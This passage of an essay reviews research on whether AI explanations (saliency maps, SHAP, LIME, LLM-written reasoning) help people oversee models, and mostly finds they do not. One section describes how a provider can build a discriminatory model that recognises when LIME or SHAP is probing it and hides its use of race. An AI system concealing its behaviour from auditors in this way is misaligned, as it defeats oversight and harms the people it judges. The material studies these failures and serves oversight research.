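- GradCAM measures sensitivity to the network's last layer of image features, which gives a coarser map.

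A bright patch on a gradient map means the score is sensitive to small changes there. Many maps show only the size of the effect, so the radiologist can't tell whether the patch raised or lowered the disease score. She also can't tell what the tool detected in the patch. If the base of the left lung lights up, the tool may be responding to fluid, a rib or the edge of a pacemaker.

### Maps that ignore the model

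In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimum requirement for these maps. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different once the learned weights are replaced with random ones. They made this replacement in trained image networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and drew new maps at each stage.

Gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a version of GradCAM combined with it, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients maps changed only in part. The signs of their values were scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the outline of the bird in the photograph after several layers had been randomised.

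In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so nothing in an image predicted its label. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

The researchers compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses no trained model. The two looked strikingly similar. People expect a good explanation of a bird picture to highlight the bird, and tracing the outlines does that. A radiologist who trusts a heat map because it follows the anatomy may therefore be looking at a tracing of the image rather than evidence of how the model works.

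These tests can rule out an explanation method but can't confirm that one works. Plain gradients depend on the model's weights, so they could serve as explanations, but an overseer may still misread them.

### Methods that disagree

If several methods gave the same explanation, an overseer would have some reason to believe it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) on models for tables, text and images. Their measures included the share of top features that two methods have in common, and a stricter version that counted only the features both methods ranked in the same position.

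On the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on credit data with 20 features, and at least as great for a neural network as for a simpler model. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both worked with large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 when both worked with single pixels.

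Of 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 21 had often seen explanations disagree in their work. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the denial. The researchers also showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

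The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the bank example, SHAP ranks the job above savings when the comparison group is all applicants, and savings above the job when the group is people with jobs. Both calculations are correct, but a loan officer who sees only a ranked list cannot tell what it measures.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more with each other. That would spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful than agreement that arises without it.

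### Explanations that a provider can fake

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) examined what a dishonest provider could do by building models that discriminate while their explanations look harmless.

The trick exploits the altered copies that LIME and SHAP both use. SHAP, for example, may combine one person's age with another person's years of employment and produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work. Such copies are often easy to tell from real cases, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them. They built a model that uses race alone when a case looks real and an irrelevant feature when it looks like an altered copy. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly test the model's use of the irrelevant feature.

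For the COMPAS data, the discriminatory model labelled defendants high-risk if they were African American and low-risk otherwise. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature 0 before the attack. After the attack, it gave race 0 and the irrelevant feature 0.42. The irrelevant feature replaced race at the top of the LIME explanation for every defendant in the test set. The attack on SHAP worked for 84% of defendants, but it also changed some decisions, with the disguised model agreeing with the original in 91% of cases.

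An auditor with real cases would have caught this model just by counting how many defendants of each race it labelled high-risk. The fraud works only against someone who relies on the explanation. This is a problem for the AI Act, which lets the provider choose the explanation method, and a reason to test a system's behaviour directly.

### What attributions leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can mislead even when everyone is honest and the computation is exact. The proof uses two properties that both methods have, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the values assigned to the features add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then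 each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

If a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's SHAP value to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose a model predicts from an applicant's income that she has a 70% chance of repayment, and the average prediction is 50%. Income then gets a value of +20 percentage points. It gets the same value whether the predicted chance rises, falls or stays flat as income increases from her level, so she cannot learn from it whether earning more would help.

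The theorem extends this to any class of models rich enough to include fairly simple functions made of straight pieces, which covers neural networks of reasonable size. For any SHAP value and any behaviour near the case in question, some model in the class has both. Suppose an auditor wants to use SHAP values to decide whether an X-ray tool responds to a watermark. Her rule has a sensitivity, the chance it is guaranteed to have of flagging a model that responds, and a specificity, the chance it is guaranteed to have of clearing a model that doesn't. Whatever rule she uses,

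specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If her rule is guaranteed to flag at least 80% of the cases it should flag, it can't be guaranteed to clear more than 20% of the cases it should clear. A coin weighted to flag 80% of the time would give the same guarantees.

Guarantees concern the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on the models people train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested the methods on two tasks: predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and finding the features to which the output was sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

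Their alternative is to skip the explanation and query the model. To find out whether it responds to a watermark, the auditor changes the watermark many times and records the output. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, and she wants to detect an effect of size ε when the feature varies over a range δ, then n random queries never raise a false alarm and find the effect with probability

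1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries find it 92% of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels that could interact in any way, the researchers estimate about 20,000 queries, which is a lot for a person but not for a computer. Testing the model this way is close to what Krishnan recommended on philosophical grounds, and it has the same limitation, which is that the auditor must already suspect the watermark.

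*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even on extremely simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If income and savings nearly always rise together, one training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on savings. A faithful ranking would have to put income first for one model and savings first for the other. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore give similar applicants different main reasons from one month to the next, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

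### When an explanation rules anything out

An overseer should know more about the model after reading an explanation than she knew from the prediction alone. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use this idea to define an informative explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* and ask which methods meet the definition.

Suppose she knows that the model belongs to some class F, such as all decision trees. Once she sees the prediction for case x, she can rule out every model in F that would have predicted something else. Call the remaining set F_predict. The explanation may rule out more, which leaves the smaller set F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other cases and list every pattern of predictions on S that the models in each set could produce. The explanation is informative if some patterns may have dropped off the list:

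Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the second list contains everything in the first and at least one more item. If the two lists are the same for practically every sample of any size, the explanation is uninformative, and she knows no more about how the model treats other cases than she did before.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if she knows that |
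|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the nearest | | No extra knowledge needed for these classes |

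The proof for gradients is the easiest to picture. Any model that gives the right prediction for x can be altered in a tiny region around x so that it has the gradient in the explanation. If the region is small enough, it contains none of the sampled cases, so their predictions stay the same. The gradient therefore rules out no pattern of predictions for those cases. The same argument works for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more would not help.

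Explanations can still be useful, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorems cover only tabular data and concern what an overseer can conclude with certainty, whereas a doctor usually relies on what is likely. Few real models contain bends as sharp as those in the proofs. However, the definition of an informative explanation is very lenient, because an explanation qualifies even if it narrows down the model's possible behaviour only in a minute region around the case. The researchers call informativeness necessary but "by no means sufficient".

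Even so, the result means that an overseer can safely draw a conclusion from one of these explanations only if she already knows that the model is fairly simple, or at least that it behaves steadily around this case. She cannot learn this from the explanation, so she should ask someone to test the model and tell her what they find.

### Shortcuts that explanations helped to find

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from developers and auditors, who study a model at length before anyone relies on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier that recognised horses well. Their heat maps showed that it was often responding to a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer found a horse,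 and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier found one. The paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' body language. The researchers also used software to sort thousands of heat maps into clusters, so that they could spot unusual patterns without looking through every map.

*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave et al., 2021) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with great accuracy. The films of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, so the networks could use differences between the sources to tell the two groups apart. Saliency maps and computer-altered films suggested that the networks relied on features outside the lungs, such as the printed markers that show left and right. The researchers then swapped markers between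 films and confirmed that this changed the networks' output.

The networks did much worse on films from new hospitals, so ordinary testing also showed that something was wrong. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, and a model that relies on them will pass a test there. A good result on outside films therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned to recognise the disease, which is a challenge to the limits view.

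In a third case, testing subgroups of patients revealed a network's weakness. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) tested a network that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on a large public set of X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The probability that the network scored a random X-ray with pneumothorax above a random one without it was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain but 0.77 for those without one, who had not yet been treated and most needed the condition to be detected.

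The researchers found this without having to explain how the network worked. A radiologist labelled the films by whether they showed a drain, and the researchers compared the network's results with and without one. But the public dataset had no such labels, so someone first had to realise that drains might matter. A heat map highlighting the drain could have suggested the idea, but so could a radiologist's knowledge of how doctors treat a collapsed lung.

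In all three cases, researchers settled the question with a test in which they removed a tag, swapped a marker or split the results. In the first two, explanations gave them the idea for the test, which partly answers the objection that testers find only the failures they think of. The explanations contributed to the systemic layer of oversight, where the researchers had time to follow up what they saw.

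### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Cases where explanations exposed a shortcut cannot show how often explanations miss one. To test this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in the training data in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One task was to estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if no shortcut moved more than 10%.

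Heat maps of films with a visible tag showed the tag when the researchers knew what to look for. Blur was much harder to detect. The methods also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even for normal models that did not rely on it.

The harder condition was meant to resemble real life, where an engineer doesn't know about the tag and looks at explanations of ordinary films. Across the settings tested, the explanations did not conclusively distinguish a model that relied on a shortcut from one that didn't. This makes sense, because a heat map of a film without a tag can't highlight the tag.

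They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who had not been warned about possible shortcuts failed to detect them with any of the three explanation methods. For those who had been warned, the only method that helped was one that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names in advance, and it helped only with visible shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which evaluates explanations differently, argues, however, that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

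How often the shortcut appears probably explains much of the difference between these experiments and the success with the horses. The photographer's tag was in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone who looked at 20 heat maps of horses had about a 99% chance of seeing at least one with the tag. If a hospital tag appears on one film in 50, the chance of seeing it in 20 maps is only about a third. A safety team can improve its odds by clustering thousands of maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but a radiologist who sees one map at a time can't. A shortcut such as background blur doesn't show up as a bright spot on any map.

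### Explanations with a stated range

If an explanation is safe to use only where the model behaves steadily, the provider could work out where that is and state it. Some of the researchers behind the informativeness result proposed this in October 2026, under the name Explanation Cards. A card supplements an ordinary explanation with the range of cases for which the explanation holds and plain instructions on what the reader may and may not conclude from it.

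Their example of a loan card uses German data from the time of the Deutschmark (DM), and a decision tree as the model. It has four parts:

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The bank rejected the application because the applicant has no savings. She should open a savings account and save 100 DM. |
| Range of the advice | It holds as long as she has more than 100 DM in savings and does not open a checking account. Her housing and other credit make no difference. |
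| Warning | Changes in her job, the number of her dependants or other features may alter the decision. |
| Similar applicants | Applicants under 26.5 years with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same decision and the same advice. |

The first part alone is an ordinary counterfactual, with all the gaps that the applicant with $4,000 faced. The second part fills some of those gaps, because she now knows that saving 150 DM would also work and that opening a checking account in the meantime could ruin her chances.

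The provider can read the range off the tree. Each branch on the way to a decision sets a condition, such as savings above 100 DM, and all cases that meet these conditions get the same answer. A counterfactual is stable if every feature has a lower and an upper limit, and the model gives the favourable answer whenever all features are within their limits. The researchers prove that a stable counterfactual is informative, even if the model could be any continuous function. Knowing only that more savings never hurt is not enough to make a counterfactual informative.

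They also designed a card for the doctor who uses SHAP. It shows the values for age among the 50 patients most similar to hers, and two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest change in the prediction when only age changes. If the lines are close together, she can read the plot as most people would. If they are far apart, she sees a warning that the plot doesn't show how age affects the prediction. This kind of card is useful partly because it will sometimes make an explanation less persuasive.

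A loan officer who oversees the system would get both a reason and a limit from the card, and each makes the other more useful. The reason concerns savings, which she can check against the applicant's bank statements. The limit shows how far that reason applies, and it may also reveal a strange rule. She might well ask why someone should be refused a loan for opening a checking account, much as a doctor would object to a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

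The example favours the method, though, because a decision tree has exact boxes. If the tree is small enough, the officer could read it directly, as Rudin would prefer. For a large neural network, the provider would have to estimate the range by trying many nearby cases, and it might miss some where the answer changes. The cards cover tabular data, so they would not yet help the radiologist with her X-ray tool. The provider still writes the card, and the researchers leave it to future studies to test whether cards prevent misreadings.

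The range on the card also shows where the explanation applies, not how accurate the model is. The officer learns which applicants get the same decision for the same reason, but not how many of them would have repaid. The last part of the card defines a group, applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings. If the bank has lent to such people before, it can count how many repaid and add that number to the card.

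## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation is useful to an overseer only if she makes better decisions with it than without it. Researchers have tested this by giving people an AI system's advice, with or without an explanation, and recording what they decide. In most of these experiments, explanations made people agree with the system more often but did little to help them notice when it was wrong. Explanations seem to help more when people can quickly check them against something other than the system.

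### More agreement or better judgement

Suppose again that the radiologist flags 70% of the X-ray tool's wrong outputs and 20% of its right ones. After the hospital adds heat maps, she flags 50% of the wrong outputs and 8% of the right ones. Her sensitivity d′, which measures how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, rises only from 1.37 to 1.41. Her criterion c, the threshold of suspicion at which she objects, rises from 0.16 to 0.70, which means she accepts more of the tool's outputs, whether they are right or wrong.

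Whether this looks like an improvement depends on how often the tool is wrong. If there are only two possible verdicts, flagging a wrong output corrects it and flagging a right one introduces an error.

| Tool's error rate | Heat maps | Errors she misses per 1,000 films | Right outputs she overrules | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 30 | 180 | 79.0% |
| 10% | Yes | 50 | 72 | 87.8% |
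| 50% | No | 150 | 100 | 75.0% |
| 50% | Yes | 250 | 40 | 71.0% |

If the tool is wrong on 10% of films, her accuracy rises by almost nine points even though she misses 20 more errors, but if it is wrong on half of them, her accuracy falls. So the same heat maps could appear to help in one experiment and harm in another only because the researchers chose different error rates. In the 10% case, she would have been more accurate if she had accepted every output, since the tool alone is right 90% of the time.

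### A transparent model of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a simple formula of the kind Rudin recommends. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people also saw a short formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, some saw a longer version with eight features, and others saw no formula.

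In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who didn't see the formula, although both groups would have done better on average by accepting them. The researchers deliberately ended with an apartment that the model priced far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added the full amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

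This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if seeing a model's reasoning helped people catch its errors. The formula showed exactly what was wrong with the model, but people who saw it were worse at spotting the resulting error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded these people, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the other, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less. Participants who got the warning departed further from the bad predictions, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant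 difference. The warning pointed out a case that the model might not handle well without explaining how the model worked, so it was closer to knowledge of the system's limits.

The formula did help the researchers choose the trap apartments. They read its coefficients to work out where it would go wrong, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. So transparency helped specialists look for failures in advance but hindered people pricing one apartment at a time.

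### Explanations for right and wrong advice

Some earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy, but they would be more accurate still if they left the decision to it.

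Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short written argument.

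On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, making them more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different, and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The experiment also included explanations written by a person, in case the automatic ones were poor, but these did not produce significantly better decisions.

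On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could get those cases right on their own, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. If so, their ability to do the task protected them. An overseer has less of this protection when the system draws on knowledge she lacks.

### Clinicians and a biased model

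An experiment with clinicians gave results similar to those of the beer-review experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays.

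Every clinician saw predictions from an ordinary model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. For a biased model, these highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density, so they contained a clue to the fault.

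| Advice | Change from the clinicians' own accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This is not good evidence that heat maps help clinicians resist a biased model. But it doesn't show that they are useless, because at the top of the interval they would undo more than half of the damage.

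The clue may have done so little because a heat map can highlight bone but cannot show that the model is using bone as a sign of age and age as a substitute for a diagnosis. The clinician has to work that out herself, for one patient, while thinking about everything else in the notes.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so there is little good clinical evidence either way.

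### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

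People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made little difference to the second comparison:

| What people saw | Average effect g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| An explanation | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No confidence score | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
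| A confidence score | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |

Neither explanations nor confidence scores changed the average significantly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to spend less effort on both.

That advice may be too strong. The table averages results for highlighted words, heat maps and written arguments, so it won't show whether some kinds of explanation help while others do harm. Results varied enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than others. They also pooled measures of overall performance, which can stay the same or even improve while an overseer catches fewer errors, as in the heat map example.

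Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment that used the same design for each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

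This is a problem for human oversight, because organisations often buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff. An overseer might still be worth having if she prevents rare but disastrous errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, and that benefit would barely show up in average accuracy.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose, which is easier to read and to believe than a list of SHAP values. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was right about 70% of the time on these tasks. Some also saw explanations written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive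 style.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style did not increase agreement the most, perhaps because readers found it overdone.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problem themselves. High school graduates judged a language model's answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Depending on their group, they saw the answer alone or with the reasoning the model had written before answering, a summary of that reasoning,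 an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

The published figures are enough to calculate d′ and c for each group, treating a wrong answer as the signal:

| What people saw | Wrong answers they rejected | Right answers they rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| The model's written reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
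| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was as high as that of people who saw two-sided arguments. These results do not fit well with the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning was persuasive but not informative. The two-sided arguments differed in that they left response bias (c) almost unchanged, whereas the model's reasoning and the one-sided argument made people more likely to accept answers.

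These results are all uncertain because each group had only 25 people. The difference in d′ between any two rows has a 95% margin of error of about 0.5, so even the rise from 0.16 to 0.57 could be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Those who found the model's reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. So when the reasoning failed to convince a reader, that was some evidence that the answer was wrong. The argument that overseers should understand a system's reasoning depends on this effect, but the effect was modest here, and people who were convinced by the reasoning gained little from it.

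*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports a small benefit from written explanations. They raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined several types of data into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart.

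The models that Marusich's and Palod's teams used are old by late-2026 standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to find, and models that write better can produce more convincing explanations for wrong answers.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested explanations that had little chance of working. A radiologist who has looked at a heat map, for example, still has to read the film. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that explanations rarely do.

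In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people catch an AI's errors in solving mazes. The AI suggested an exit, and the explanation showed a route to it. In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves about as quickly as they could check the route, and the explanation did not make them less likely to accept wrong answers. In a hard maze, checking the route was much less work than finding one, and the explanation did make them less likely to accept wrong answers. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

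The same trade-off applies to the radiologist. Suppose the tool is wrong on one film in 100. If she reads every film in full, at five minutes each, she spends 500 minutes for each error she finds. If an explanation lets her check each output in 15 seconds, she spends 25 minutes. For example, a tool that reports an enlarged heart could draw one line across the heart and another across the chest, and give the ratio of their lengths. She could see at a glance whether the lines end in the right places.

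Explanations help her check the films the tool flags much more than the films it clears. She can verify that a heart is too wide by looking at two lines, but to verify that a film shows no disease she has to search all of it, and no explanation can point to a shadow the tool missed. Explanations that make answers easy to check may therefore do little to help her catch missed disease, which is often the more dangerous error.

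Checking the lines also doesn't require the explanation to be faithful. If the heart really is too wide, the verdict is right, even if the tool reached it in some other way. The lines help the radiologist by giving evidence about the patient, whether or not they show the tool's actual reason. This is close to the "algorithmic justifiability" that Muralidharan and Savulescu proposed. It supports understanding a system's reasoning less strongly than it first appears to, because checking the evidence would not reveal a system that is right for a bad reason, such as the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective.

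People also have to check the evidence that an explanation points to. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, cites earlier findings that explanations with links to sources can reduce overreliance, but that few people inspect the evidence behind the links. Checking a linked source takes more effort than checking a line drawn on an X-ray film.

### Making people think first

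An explanation can also fail because the overseer already knows the system's answer when she reads it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that interrupt this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One design asked people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. Another made them wait for the AI's advice, and a third showed it only on request. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a hospital that chooses software by staff preference may end up with a less effective design.

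The apartment experiment in which people estimated prices first also supports this. But deciding first does not by itself make explanations useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, but was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, even though their confidence rose over the three stages. They had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so their lower accuracy means they were rejecting a lot of good advice. People who are usually wrong on their own gain little from comparing their answer with the system's.

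For a radiologist, who can read films well, the main problem is that the tool saves her no time if she reads every film before looking at its result. A hospital could keep most of the time savings by requiring her to read the film first only where it has reason to expect errors, such as on portable films.

### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that a recommendation followed by a justification leaves a person little to do except accept or reject it. He proposes that the person choose which hypotheses to consider and the system supply evidence for and against each. The radiologist might ask about pneumonia and heart failure, and the tool would show her the evidence on the film for and against each diagnosis without recommending one.

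The two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested are a partial version of this. People who saw them rejected more wrong answers than any other group, and rejected fewer right answers than people who saw no explanation. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by highlighting the evidence for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as the researchers had hoped. But doubting the AI only helps people who can then find the right answer, and their decisions were not significantly better overall.

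In both experiments people still saw the AI's answer, so neither tests Miller's full proposal. The proposal is also hard to put into practice, because there is nearly always something to say against a correct diagnosis. If a tool gives three points on each side for every film, it makes strong and weak cases look alike. The tool would have to show how much each point matters, and someone would have to test whether those weights are right.

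### What this implies for design

These results favour showing an overseer less about the model and more evidence she can check. When the tool flags a film, it should show the measurement or finding that would settle whether the flag is correct. When it clears a film, it should not show a reassuring picture, because the picture gives her nothing to verify. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, and alerting her when a case is unusual. A hospital could do both and still use explanations, by sending the heat maps to its safety team instead of the overseer.

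A hospital should also be wary of judging explanations by how helpful people find them. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people found the one-sided argument helpful most often (83% of the time), but they caught the fewest wrong answers with it.

### How far the experiments resemble real oversight

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who spent 15 to 20 minutes on a task for a few dollars. Palod and colleagues paid a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement. A radiologist, by contrast, has years of training, a patient who may die and other films to read. Expertise alone may make little difference, though. The clinicians and neurosurgeons gained little from heat maps, and Vaccaro and colleagues found the same average effect (−0.23) for experts and non-experts.

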